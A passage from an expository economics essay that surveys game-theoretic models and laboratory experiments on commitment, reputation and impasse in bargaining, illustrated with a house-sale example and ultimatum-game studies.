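In practice the other side may know something about a commitment without knowing it exactly. A well-known 1995 result by the economist Kyle Bagwell, which Poulsen discusses, suggests that even a tiny chance of error could remove the advantage of committing first. In Bagwell's game, one firm commits itself and a rival then responds to a report of what it did. Suppose the report is occasionally wrong and both firms choose their actions without randomising. The rival already knows what the first firm will do in equilibrium, so it dismisses any surprising report as a mistake. The first firm then cannot influence the rival by doing something different, so it loses its whole advantage and might as well choose as if both moved at once.

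Later work made the result look less drastic. Poulsen describes a model by Vardy in which the second party has to pay to see the first party's choice. Any cost, however small, destroys the original equilibrium, but if the cost is low, the game has another in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to the original. In a 2004 laboratory test, Morgan and Vardy found that the first mover kept its advantage when looking was cheap, and that fewer people paid to look as the price rose.

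Wolitzky applies the same idea to bargaining and finds a loss that grows with the size of the errors. Suppose the buyer offers the seller a long contract whose price, repairs, fixtures and dates together determine how they split the $5,000. The buyer knows what the contract is worth to each of them, but the seller can judge this only roughly. The contract may even leave the seller worse off than not selling.

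If the seller accepted every contract, the buyer would write the harshest one he could. So the seller has to turn some contracts down, which he will do only if he expects to gain nothing by accepting them. In the equilibrium Wolitzky concentrates on, the buyer claims the whole gain from the sale, and the seller accepts whenever the contract looks good enough to him. Sometimes it looks worse than it is and he rejects it, so the sale is lost even though both know what the house is worth to the other. The buyer would have left the seller a little more to save the sale, but the seller could not tell such a contract from the one he rejected, so the extra money would only slightly improve the chance of a deal.

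In Wolitzky's example with normally distributed errors, the parties agree 70% of the time, and doubling the size of the errors cuts this to 38%. In the house sale, the buyer's expected gain would drop from $3,500 to $1,900, and the seller's would be zero in both cases. These errors are very large (at the higher level, a typical error is as big as the whole gain), and the chance of disagreement falls towards zero as they shrink. There is also always an equilibrium in which the buyer claims too much and the seller rejects everything.

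The buyer cannot solve the problem by telling the seller that the contract is generous, since the buyer would want to say that about any contract. A cash payment that the seller can count helps only if it can be large enough to make up for the worst terms the buyer might have hidden. The buyer can then write the harshest possible contract and add enough cash to compensate, and the seller will always accept.

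Wolitzky also looks at parties that take turns making offers and misread each other's. In the equilibria most favourable to either side, each does better when its own offers are clear and it reads the other's badly. He gives the example of a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive, whose partners receive clear contracts and know that she will hardly read their counteroffers. This fits Schelling's remark about the party that cannot receive messages. However, in the example with 38% agreement, letting the parties take turns reduces the chance that any one offer succeeds to less than 10%, if a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents.

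Seeing badly is less of an advantage to a party that faces the same claimant repeatedly, such as a government whose neighbour keeps building on disputed islands. The government can deter large claims by fighting whenever the building seems to cross a certain line, but it will be tempted to let a small violation pass. If both governments see the same evidence, the neighbour notices when this happens, and the threat of losing all credibility can keep the first government to its policy. If only the first government sees the evidence, the neighbour can't tell when it ignores a violation, so it always lets violations pass and the neighbour claims more. Wolitzky proves this for strategies that depend only on what both sides can observe, and concludes that a party hoping to deter claims can gain by committing to publish what it sees. He mentions firms and governments that hide cyberattacks against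 them, which makes future attacks harder to deter.

### When nobody can tell whether a party could concede

The seller may know the buyer's demand and still not know whether the buyer could accept less. The buyer might be bound by a board or a bet, or simply be stubborn. Economists model this by supposing that a party has some chance of being an obstinate type, which never accepts less than its demand. A flexible party can then gain by behaving like an obstinate one. In his 1991 textbook on game theory, Myerson analysed an early version in which only one side might be obstinate. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul analysed a version in which either side might be.

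They found that once the parties have taken up their initial positions, the procedure for making offers hardly matters, as long as both can make them often. The talks become a contest over who gives in first, often called a war of attrition. The survey *Reputational Bargaining* describes a simple version. The buyer demands a share aB of the gain and the seller a share aS, and the two add up to more than 1. At any moment either can concede and take what the other's demand leaves, but an obstinate party never does. The parties discount later gains at the rates rB and rS.

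A flexible seller who concedes now gets 1 − aB. If he waits a short time instead, the delay costs him rS × (1 − aB) per unit of time. In return the buyer might concede first, and then the seller gets aS instead of 1 − aB, which is better by aB + aS − 1. If this chance is worth more than the delay, the seller will not concede yet, and if it is worth less he will concede immediately. For the contest to go on, with either side liable to give way at any time, the two have to balance. The buyer must therefore concede at the rate

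rS × (1 − aB)/(aB + aS − 1)

The formula for the seller's rate is the same with B and S exchanged. Each side's rate depends on the other's impatience, because it is the rate that keeps the other willing to wait.

Suppose that both demand 60% of the $5,000, so the buyer offers $17,000 and the seller asks for $18,000. Each gets $2,000 by conceding and $3,000 if the other concedes first. If both discount at 0.1 a month, waiting costs each about $200 a month, for the chance of an extra $1,000. Each side therefore concedes at a rate of $200/$1,000, or 0.2 a month.

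As the months pass without a concession, each side grows more suspicious that the other is obstinate, since a flexible party would probably have given way by now. With a concession rate of 0.2, this suspicion grows by a factor of about 1.22 every month. If the seller initially sees a 10% chance that the buyer is obstinate, and the buyer sees a 1% chance that the seller is, the seller would become certain after about 11.5 months and the buyer after 23.

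But both sides have to reach certainty at the same time. Suppose the seller became certain after 11.5 months that the buyer was inflexible, while the buyer still thought the seller was probably flexible. A flexible seller would have to concede then. The buyer would foresee this and would not concede shortly before that date, so the seller would gain nothing by waiting through those last weeks and would concede earlier. By the same reasoning, a sudden burst of concessions can happen only at the very beginning.

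So the seller's probability of being obstinate has to rise to match the buyer's at the start. If he concedes at once with probability p, then a seller who has not conceded looks obstinate with probability 0.01/(1 − p), which equals 10% when p is 0.9. The seller therefore accepts $17,000 immediately nine times out of ten. Otherwise, both start the long contest with a 10% chance of being obstinate.

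Once the contest begins, the flexible buyer can do no better on average than to concede immediately, so his expected share is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58. For the same reason, the flexible seller's expected share is 0.40. These shares are worth $2,900 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The next figures are for other levels of suspicion, with the same demands and discount rates.

| Chance that the buyer is obstinate | Chance that the seller is obstinate | Seller concedes at once | Flexible buyer's expected gain | Flexible seller's expected gain |
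|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | $2,900 | $2,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Each side suspects that the other may be obstinate, and in this example only the ratio of the two suspicions matters. If the seller is known to be flexible, he gives in immediately, even when the chance that the buyer is obstinate is tiny. When the suspicions are equal, neither side gains from them, and delay destroys an average of $1,000 of the $5,000. A seller facing a possibly obstinate buyer would therefore want the buyer to have some doubt about the seller's ability to concede.

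These results change Schelling's argument. In the second row, a buyer who really is obstinate has an expected gain of about $2,894, slightly less than a flexible buyer who imitates him, because he never reaches agreement with an obstinate seller. The advantage therefore comes from the seller's suspicion that the buyer cannot concede, rather than from the inability itself. That suspicion is reasonable only if some buyers really are obstinate.

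A milder demand can also help. If each side has a 1% chance of being obstinate and the seller reduces his demand from 60% to 55%, asking $17,750, the buyer concedes at once with probability 0.4. The seller's expected gain rises from $2,000 to $2,300 and the buyer's from $2,000 to $2,250. Because the seller is asking for less, the buyer loses more by delaying, so a flexible seller would have to concede at a faster rate to keep the buyer waiting. A seller who doesn't concede therefore looks obstinate sooner. A milder demand can also win in Dutta's model, but there the reason is that the other side loses less by conceding.

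According to *Bargaining and Reputation*, delay disappears as each side's chance of being obstinate shrinks towards zero. If there are also many possible obstinate types, each demanding a different share, the two sides divide the gain in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so the more patient side gets more, much as in ordinary bargaining models. For example, a buyer who discounts half as fast as the seller gets two thirds.

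### Obstinate robots in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's *Bargaining and reputation* (2015) tested the model from Abreu and Gul's paper of the same title. Two players stated demands, and if these clashed, each repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. Some treatments added computer players that never gave in. As the theory predicts, people copied the obstinate players' demands, and they made many more demands above half when such players were present. But they made aggressive demands more often and took longer to agree than the theory predicts, so they lost more to conflict. Some people avoided conflict by opening with a claim of only about a third.

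Bargainers outside the laboratory can usually walk away, which should make imitating an obstinate type much less profitable. The economists Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel explained why in 2002. Suppose a party can get a third of the gain by leaving, and the other side demands 70%. Accepting would give the first party only 30%, so it leaves. A flexible party therefore has no reason to imitate an obstinate one by making that demand.

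Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested this with 392 students in Norway and Denmark. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. If both were flexible and knew it, the first proposer should ask for 53% and the other should accept. In some treatments, players knew they had a one in four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70% and refused anything less. In some treatments, either player could also end the talks, which gave each player a third of what remained. Leaving out the first three games, the shares of people who opened by demanding more than two thirds were as follows.

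| | Players could not walk away | Players could walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Robots present | about 45% | 13% |
| No robots | 11% | 10% |

In the top row, the option to walk away had the effect Compte and Jehiel predicted, and it also cut the average delay from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Between 10% and 13% of people made very high demands even when they had nothing to gain from it, and they kept doing so in later games even though their opponents routinely refused. Heggedal and colleagues count these people as naturally obstinate, though some may have been confused. By this estimate, a third or slightly more of the people in the treatment with robots and no exit were only pretending to be obstinate.

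Two other predictions failed. The option to walk away should have reduced losses by preventing delay, but people used it so often that it had no significant effect. With robots and the option to leave, the players lost 11% of the sum, and more than 80% of this loss came from people walking away. Many left when they would have earned more by staying. The demands that made people leave at once averaged 65% with robots and 61% without, so accepting would have given them 35% or 39% on average, more than the third they got by leaving. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal splits.

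The other failure was in the treatments without robots. Roughly one person in ten was naturally obstinate, so in theory flexible people should have imitated them whenever nobody could walk away. Hardly any did. Heggedal and colleagues favour the explanation that the players had no common idea of what an obstinate person would demand. A robot that always asks for 70% gives them one. Without it, somebody who demands 70% can't expect the other player to take the demand as final.

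Heggedal and colleagues tried two more variations on the treatments without an exit to check this. In the first, they limited everybody to demanding either 50% or 70%, so that 70% was the only obstinate demand. Without robots, the share demanding 70% rose by 15 percentage points, but the increase was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. With robots, it rose by 6 points, which could easily be chance. In the second variation, they told each player after the game whether the opponent had been a robot or a person. If people had copied the robots because they could be mistaken for robots themselves, this should have discouraged them, but the share demanding 70% changed by less than one point. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that the robots mattered mainly because they gave the players a shared belief about obstinacy, although the study did not measure those beliefs directly.

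## What happens when both sides bind themselves

A buyer who has bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 relies on the seller still being able to give way, which is the fourth premise. If the seller has bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, no price will satisfy both commitments. Both sides have followed Schelling's advice, and they lose a sale that would have been worth $5,000 to them combined.

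Schelling thought that people who bargain by letter, and know that their letters may cross, will be slower to commit themselves.

With the payoffs in the two-move version of the house sale, the buyer does better on average by signing for $16,000 unless the chance that the seller has signed is above 60%. The fear of a clash therefore deters him only when a clash is quite likely.

Once both letters have arrived, both sides want a way out, but they disagree about who should back down. If the seller finds a reason to drop his commitment, the price is $16,000. If the buyer does, it is $19,000. Each would therefore rather wait for the other to find an excuse. If they have staked their reputations, they can't agree to forget the commitments either, because doing so would damage those reputations. Schelling concluded that two parties may be unable to cooperate in undoing a clash even when both want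 to.

The danger disappears if only one side can use the device. In a footnote, Schelling suggested that when two cars dispute the right of way, the winner might be the first driver to become visibly insured against everything. That driver then has no reason to avoid a crash, so the other must yield. The other driver can't buy the same insurance because no company would now sell it to him. But both sides can use many devices at once, as when two governments each make promises to their own voters.

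### Commitments that sometimes fail

Unlike the signed letter in Schelling's example, a real commitment may fail to bind. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) gives the example of a climate negotiator who bases a demand on his country's emissions per person. If new measurements put those emissions higher than expected, he can no longer justify the demand and can back down.

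*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) studies two parties who can each try to bind themselves before they negotiate. An attempt costs a little and succeeds with probability q. Ellingsen and Miettinen predict what the parties will do by eliminating every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, then repeating this with the strategies that remain.

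If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them one party takes the whole gain, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts can fail, only one outcome remains. Both parties try to commit themselves to taking the whole gain, and the talks break down whenever both succeed. This happens with probability q², where q is the probability that one party's attempt succeeds.

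A much simpler game than theirs shows where the difference comes from. Each side either tries to commit to demanding the whole gain or stays flexible. If neither ends up bound, they split the gain equally, and if only one does, that side takes everything. Ignoring the small cost of trying, a side that tries to commit against a flexible opponent gets (1 + q)/2 of the gain on average, because it gets everything with probability q and half otherwise. The flexible opponent gets (1 − q)/2. If both try, each gets (1 − q²)/2 on average. In the house sale, where the gain is $5,000, each side gets $2,500 if both stay flexible.

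| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Only one side attempts: its gain | Only one side attempts: the other's gain | Both attempt: each side's gain | Both attempt: chance of impasse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,750 | $2,250 | $2,475 | 1% |
| 50% | $3,750 | $1,250 | $1,875 | 25% |
| 90% | $4,750 | $250 | $475 | 81% |
| 100% | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

When attempts to commit always succeed, this is a game of chicken. A party whose opponent attempts gets nothing either way, so it should stay flexible and save the cost. A party whose opponent stays flexible should attempt. This produces the two lopsided outcomes, in which one side attempts and the other stays flexible. In the third outcome, both choose at random. If an attempt costs $50, each side in this simple game then attempts 98% of the time, and 96% of sales fall through because both sides have committed.

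When attempts to bind oneself can fail, the best response to an opponent's attempt changes. Suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time and the seller makes one. A flexible buyer gets something only in the 10% of cases where the seller's attempt fails, and then he gets half. If the buyer also makes an attempt, he usually takes everything in those cases, and he loses nothing in the other 90%, because the seller would have left him nothing. He therefore gets $475 on average instead of $250. Making an attempt now earns more whatever the opponent does, so both sides make one, although both would get far more if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

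The incentive to attempt is fairly weak when q is high. If the other side attempts, a party gains $225 by attempting too when q is 90%, and about $25 when it is 99%. If an attempt cost more than this gain, the game would turn back into chicken.

The size of the demands matters too. If the buyer tries to commit to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, a party that stays flexible gets $1,000 even when the other's attempt succeeds. Trying to commit is then the better response only if attempts succeed less than 60% of the time. Milder demands would make yielding more attractive, but neither side has a reason to make them, because a party that ends up unbound will accept almost anything. The two sides also choose simultaneously, so the buyer cannot persuade the seller to hold back by asking for less.

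Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded in a working paper that the parties cannot reach efficient compromises even if they can freely pay each other, so the only alternative to costly conflict is for one party to have something like authority over the other. That conclusion depends on assumptions about how commitments work, and other models make different ones.

### Learning the cost of retreat too late

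In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, chance determines whether a party is bound. In Crawford's earlier model, from *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the parties decide for themselves whether to stand firm. Both parties state their demands, and each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. Neither learns how much the other would lose. A union leader, for example, may not find out how angry a retreat would make the members until the members have heard the demand.

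*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reworks the model in a form that is easy to follow with numbers. Backing down costs a party either nothing or more than the whole gain, and in the second case the party is stuck. If both can back down and do, they settle halfway between their demands. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of getting stuck, and both expect to name a price of $17,500, which would give each a certain gain of $2,500. If the buyer offers $17,000 instead, there are four possible results.

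| | Seller can back down | Seller is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer can back down** | 64% chance: price $17,250, buyer gains $2,750 | 16% chance: price $17,500, buyer gains $2,500 |
| **Buyer is stuck** | 16% chance: price $17,000, buyer gains $3,000 | 4% chance: no sale |

The buyer now gains $2,640 on average, so the lower offer is worth the risk. But the seller can reason the same way and ask for $18,000. The two are then $1,000 apart, 4% of sales fall through, and each side gains $2,400 on average, less than it would have gained at $17,500. Neither can do better by acting alone, because a buyer who offered $18,000 would gain only $2,000.

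In general, each side in this equilibrium demands a share of (1 + q)/2, where q is the chance of getting stuck, and the talks fail with probability q². Dutta shows that if q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. At higher values the parties may still run that risk. When q is 90%, they can both demand 95% of the gain and fail to agree 81% of the time. Each then gains $475 on average, more than the $250 it would get by accepting the other's demand.

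If commitments seldom hold, these losses nearly vanish. When each side has a 2% chance of getting stuck, the buyer offers $17,450, the seller asks for $17,550, and one sale in 2,500 falls through. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that in this case both sides always try to commit, make slightly incompatible demands and almost always compromise. In 2015, for example, the German union IG Metall demanded a 5.5% wage rise in one region, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%. That May, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, told the public there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour law. In July he accepted terms that broke almost all of his "red lines".

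Weak commitments can still change the terms considerably. In Tatur's model, the split depends on how likely one side is to be bound compared with the other, however small both chances are. If the buyer and seller are equally good at haggling and care only about the money, a buyer who is three times as likely to be bound gets about three quarters of the gain, so the price is $16,250. Tsipras may have hoped for an advantage of this kind, since most observers doubted that Greece would stick to its red lines.

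Dutta mainly asked what happens if both sides can see the costs of retreat before either has to back down. He describes the Indian activist Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption bill. Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about the bill's contents before anyone knew which way public opinion would swing. Rallies and opinion polls then revealed enormous support for Hazare, who would have lost credibility with those supporters by retreating. The government had less to lose and eventually backed down.

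If each cost can only be zero or prohibitive, both sides may still demand everything even when they can see the costs, and the talks fail when neither can back down. Dutta gets a very different result when the cost can also take any value in between and each side sees it slightly imprecisely.

Suppose that backing down costs the buyer and the seller the same amount, and that the buyer offers $16,000 while the seller asks for $18,000. Before that cost, the seller would gain $1,000 by backing down and the buyer would gain $2,000. If the cost is $1,500, only the buyer still gains by backing down, so he does. If it is below $1,000, either would still gain, and it seems unclear who will back down. But a buyer who estimates the cost at about $1,000 knows that the seller may have a slightly higher estimate and will then stand firm, so the buyer backs down. A seller who estimates it at a little less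 than $1,000 expects this and stands firm too. The same reasoning applies at each lower cost, down to zero.

The side with the larger demand, here the buyer, therefore backs down, and he would have done better to accept $18,000 at the outset. Each side wants its demand to be slightly smaller than the other's, and Dutta proves that the two sides never end in disagreement once the imprecision is small enough. When the two costs are independent, he reaches the same conclusion if high costs are common enough. A larger demand makes it harder for the opponent to back down, so each side has a reason to ask for less. When costs can only be zero or prohibitive, the chance that a side backs down need not depend on the demands, so disagreement can persist.

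In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, too, the chance that a commitment holds doesn't depend on what each side demands, so nothing restrains the demands. In practice, whether it depends on them probably varies from one negotiator to another. A politician who fears her voters can weigh their anger against the terms on offer, and will give in if the terms are good enough. An agent who can't reach the board cannot give in on any terms, and the chance of reaching it doesn't depend on what the other side demands.

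### Waiting for a commitment to come loose

Two parties committed to incompatible demands can also wait. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) modelled commitments that last until a random date, after which the party can make a new one. Both sides begin by committing to incompatible offers, and they agree as soon as one commitment lapses. The result is a war of attrition in which both sides know that the commitments are real, and chance determines which lapses first. In the contest between possibly obstinate types, by contrast, each side waits for the other to give up pretending.

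The terms follow from what a newly released party could get by refusing. It could bind itself again and keep waiting, so the other side's demand has to leave it at least as much as waiting is worth. A simplified version of this calculation gives the following figures for the house sale, assuming both sides discount at 10% a month and their commitments last equally long on average.

| Average life of a commitment | Buyer's offer | Seller's price | Average wait | Part of the gain lost to delay |
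|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | $17,440 | $17,560 | 1 week | 2% |
| 5 months | $17,000 | $18,000 | 2½ months | 20% |
| 20 months | $16,250 | $18,750 | 10 months | 50% |

Longer-lasting commitments allow larger demands, because a party whose commitment has lapsed would have to wait longer if it bound itself again. They also destroy more of the gain from agreement, so neither side benefits when both have them. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that terms become more equal when commitments lapse faster, and that a party can expect a larger share if it is more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk.

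The one-round commitments in Miettinen and Perea's model cause no such delay, because only the party receiving an offer has any use for one. A fixed order of moves can evidently prevent a clash even when both sides are free to commit. Recent experiments, including *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), study how people use commitments when they take turns.

### More than two parties

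Many negotiations need the consent of more than two parties. In 2002, for instance, the World Trade Organization missed one of its own deadlines because a single member prevented consensus. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, at least three parties divide a gain. In each round, each party can try to commit to voting against any proposal that gives it less than a share it has chosen, and every attempt succeeds with the same probability. A randomly chosen party then makes a proposal, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, a new round begins and the gain is worth a little less.

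When everybody has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which each party makes the largest demand that could ever succeed and hopes that nobody else's commitment will hold. An earlier version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), gives formulas for the simpler case where the proposer's own commitment lapses. If attempts to commit succeed half the time and the gain loses 10% of its value each round, the formulas imply the following.

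| Number of parties | Chance of agreement in each round | Average number of rounds | Part of the gain lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.3 | 3% |
| 5 | 31% | 3.2 | 18% |
| 10 | 2% | 51 | 83% |

Three parties might also settle at once if the voters make milder demands. With the same 10% loss each round, the two voters could each commit to 35%, leaving 30% for the proposer. The proposer would expect the same from waiting, so the proposal passes even if both commitments hold. But if one voter's commitment fails, the proposer gives that voter only 30% and keeps the extra 5%. The other voter may therefore be tempted to demand 40%, which gains 5% if the first voter's commitment fails. If that commitment holds, the talks go to another round, and the voter who demanded 40% gets something worth 30% instead of 35%. The larger demand is worthwhile if commitments fail more than half the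 time.

With three parties, an equilibrium without delay exists only if commitment attempts succeed at least 50% of the time, or about 63% if the proposer's commitment can also hold. The required figure rises with the number of parties. As in Crawford's model, disagreement is unavoidable when commitments are unreliable and still possible when they are reliable. If the parties meet very frequently, an equilibrium without delay also exists, but the equilibria with delay remain.

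Dropping unanimity removes the problem entirely, even if the new rule requires the consent of all but one. If two votes out of three are enough, a proposer who meets a voter committed to demanding 42% can win the other voter's support instead. Expecting this, each voter has a reason to demand slightly less than the other, until nobody insists on more than they would have accepted anyway and agreement is immediate.

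Unanimity can still be a reasonable rule. In the majority version with three parties, every deal leaves someone with nothing. The parties expect equal shares on average only because chance decides who that will be, so a country that expected to lose every time would have good reason to keep its veto. The model also leaves out private information and any harm a decision does to those who vote against it. Majority rule can't help two parties bargaining alone, because neither can make the deal without the other.

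### Commitments that fit together

Two parties can both bind themselves and still reach a deal if their commitments are compatible. Suppose that commitments are certain, free and permanent, and that the buyer commits to paying no more than $17,500 while the seller simultaneously commits to accepting no less. The buyer cannot do better with another commitment, because a lower limit would prevent the sale and a higher one would gain him nothing. The seller cannot do better either, so the even split is an equilibrium.

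The reasoning applies to any game in which the players have settled on choices that nobody wants to change alone. If each player commits to the choice it was going to make anyway, the others' best choices stay the same, so the ability to commit need not destroy an agreement that was possible without it. In 2009, the economist Ludovic Renou studied games with a commitment stage of this kind, as did Sophie Bade and colleagues in *Bilateral Commitment*.

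This reassurance is limited, because every other price in the range is an equilibrium for the same reason. An impasse in which the buyer has bound himself to $15,000 and the seller to $20,000 is also an equilibrium, since neither could gain by giving way alone.

The even split also depends on commitments being free. If committing cost $50, the seller would do better to stay flexible and accept the buyer's $17,500. But a buyer who expects the seller to stay flexible will demand much more than half, which leads back to Ellingsen and Miettinen's lopsided outcomes. If commitments can fail, each side is tempted to ask for more than half in case the other side's commitment fails. In Crawford's model, each side always does so when commitments hold less than half the time.

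A shared idea of fairness might lead both sides to the same price. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen studies which ways of bargaining would spread in a population if the successful ones multiplied. When the size of the gain is certain, the strategy that wins is to accept half or more and refuse anything less. People who follow it are obstinate, but their demands are always compatible. When the size is uncertain, more flexible behaviour tends to appear.

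### Commitments that depend on each other

All of these commitments hold whatever the other side does. Schelling also considered commitments that depend on the other side's choice. In one of his small games, a player can get the outcome he wants only by committing to punish one of the opponent's choices and reward the other, which Schelling called "both a promise and a threat".

If each side can make its commitment depend on the other's, they may be able to escape the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the buyer leaves a binding instruction with a lawyer. It commits the buyer to paying no more than $15,100 unless the seller leaves the same instruction, in which case the buyer is not committed to any price. A seller who leaves the same instruction can expect to settle at about $17,500. If he leaves no instruction, he gains only $100, and if he binds himself to $19,000, there is no sale. Each side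 therefore does best to leave this instruction when the other does.

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed that in games between two players, conditional commitments can support essentially any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, including cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The result requires each side's commitment to respond reliably to the other's, so both must be legible and enforceable. The arrangement would fail if a lawyer misread the seller's instruction or a court refused to enforce the buyer's.

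Conditional commitments can also clash. The buyer's lawyer could draft an instruction that sets the price at $16,000 if the seller signs an identical one and rules out a sale otherwise. The seller's lawyer could do the same at $19,000. Because the instructions differ, neither condition is met, and the sale falls through just as it did when the letters crossed. Conditional commitments can support almost any division of the gain, so the parties still have to settle on one, and each has a reason to commit first to the version it prefers.

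Other combinations have no clear meaning. Suppose each party promises to stay flexible if the other does and to insist on the whole gain otherwise. They would keep these promises if both stayed flexible, but also if both insisted, and the wording doesn't settle which they should do. Or suppose the buyer will bind himself if and only if the seller does not, while the seller will bind himself if and only if the buyer does. No outcome satisfies both conditions. If the buyer binds himself, the seller must too, and then the buyer must not. If the buyer stays free, the seller must too, and then the buyer must bind himself.

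Kalai and his colleagues avoid such circles by fixing beforehand which commitments each player can choose and how each commitment responds to every choice the other player could make. Two strangers negotiating over a house have no such list. They would have to agree on one before either had committed to anything, and a party that expected to commit first would have little reason to wait for that agreement.

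## What laboratory experiments on binding found

The conditional instructions in the last example, like most of the earlier models, rely on the fifth premise, that people act on their own payoffs rather than on spite or a sense of fairness. Schelling's house sale requires the seller to accept $1,000 from a buyer who has just arranged to get $4,000. People do not always accept such terms. In the experiment with obstinate robots, many players rejected demands they would have done better to accept.

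### The ultimatum game

Economists usually study such refusals with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer should be able to keep nearly everything. But Chlaß and Miettinen cite a survey of more than thirty years of these experiments in which proposers offer 40% to 50% on average. Responders are very likely to refuse offers of 20% or less, and Schelling's seller gets 20% of the gain.

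In ultimatum game experiments, the responder is often asked to name a minimum acceptable offer before seeing the proposal, and a computer then rejects anything lower. This minimum can influence the proposal only if the proposer sees it first. If the responder also can't lower it, it is a commitment in Schelling's sense, and the game becomes a test of his argument.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth's *Bargaining under a deadline* (2003) tested a variant in which the proposer can make a better offer after each refusal. The talks end only when the responder accepts or the proposer stops improving the offer. In theory, this should leave the proposer with almost nothing, because the responder can keep refusing for as long as the proposer has anything left to give. Yet the results were not very different from those of the ordinary ultimatum game, so being able to concede hurt these proposers much less than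 the theory implies.

### Twelve euros and a visible minimum

The most direct test of the fifth premise is Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, which appeared as a discussion paper in 2025 and in a journal in January 2026. In Jena, Germany, 288 students bargained in pairs over how to divide €12 in whole euros. Each student was either a proposer or a responder for all 16 rounds and met a new opponent in each round. If a pair reached no deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so an agreement gave the pair €10 more than no deal.

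A third of the students played the ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer could not see the responder's minimum acceptable share. Another third played a version in which the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, and the responder could later raise it but not lower it. The rest played a version in which both players simultaneously committed to a minimum share, saw each other's commitments and then played the ultimatum game within those limits.

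If everybody cares only about money, the proposer gets the whole €12 in the first version. In the second, the responder should commit to €10, which leaves the proposer €2, the same as no deal. The third version, like the house sale with commitments on both sides, has many equilibria. But a proposer who has any doubt about what the responder will commit to does better to wait, see that commitment and match it. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predicted that proposers would not commit themselves and that responders would again demand €10.

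No responder committed to €10. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average commitment at about €6.40, but their method treats a commitment to €6 as lying anywhere between €6 and just under €7. The plain average was therefore probably close to €6, which was also the most common choice. The hidden minimums in the ordinary game were about €2.50 lower.

| | Hidden minimum | Responder commits | Both can commit |
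|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's predicted earnings | €0 | €10 | €10 |
| Responder's actual earnings | €3.60 | €5.90 | €6.00 |
| Proposer's actual earnings | €5.90 | €5.70 | €6.10 |
| Chance of agreement | about 75% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

(The earnings come from a trend fitted to all 16 rounds, so the last column adds up to slightly more than €12. The 75% follows from the earnings in the first column.)

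Responders who could commit earned €1.24 more on average over the whole experiment, and about €2.30 more by the end. The Jena proposers lost almost nothing, whereas in Schelling's example the buyer's whole gain comes out of the seller's share. The responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed, because proposers in the ordinary game became greedier with practice and responders kept refusing about a quarter of the offers. Chlaß and Miettinen had predicted no difference in efficiency between the three versions of the game.

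Part of this benefit may have come from the information alone. A proposer who sees a minimum of €6 knows which offer will succeed, instead of having to guess at a hidden minimum. No version of the experiment let responders announce a minimum that they could still change, so the results do not separate the effect of showing the minimum from the effect of being unable to change it.

When only responders could commit, proposers lost their usual advantage, but it did not pass to responders. Chlaß and Miettinen found no significant difference in earnings between the two roles, and the early rounds favoured proposers. They nevertheless write in their conclusion that responders earned more.

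When both sides could commit, proposers did so too, although in theory they could only lose by it. The two sides' commitments clashed fairly often at first, but by the final rounds almost every commitment in either role was €5 or €6, and impasses had practically disappeared. The models in which both sides demand everything and talks usually break down poorly describe these rounds, where every attempt to commit succeeded and both players could see an equal split.

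### Why they stopped at six euros

A responder who commits to €6 might want a fair result, or might fear that the proposer would reject a less equal one. Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations.

A dislike of unequal outcomes would explain the refusals in the ordinary game. But proposers in that game asked for more than half of the money most of the time, and Chlaß and Miettinen argue that the same dislike should have restrained them as much as it restrained the responders who could commit.

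The comparison depends on whether one measures shares of the €12 or gains from agreement. Proposers offered about 40% of the €12 on average and so kept €7.20, which was €5.20 more than they would have had without a deal. A responder who committed to €6 was asking for €6 more than she would have had without one. The theory's predictions are about the gain from agreement, and by that measure the committed responders asked for slightly more than the proposers did. They look restrained only as a share of the €12, where they asked for 50% and the proposers kept about 60%. The players evidently cared about how the €12 was divided, because an equal split of the gain would have given the proposer €7 and the responder €5, rather than €6 each.

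Another possibility is that people make mistakes more often when the mistakes lose them less money. This can explain why responders avoided very large demands, which leave the proposer little reason to agree. But it also implies that proposers would commit to less than responders when both could commit, and they did not.

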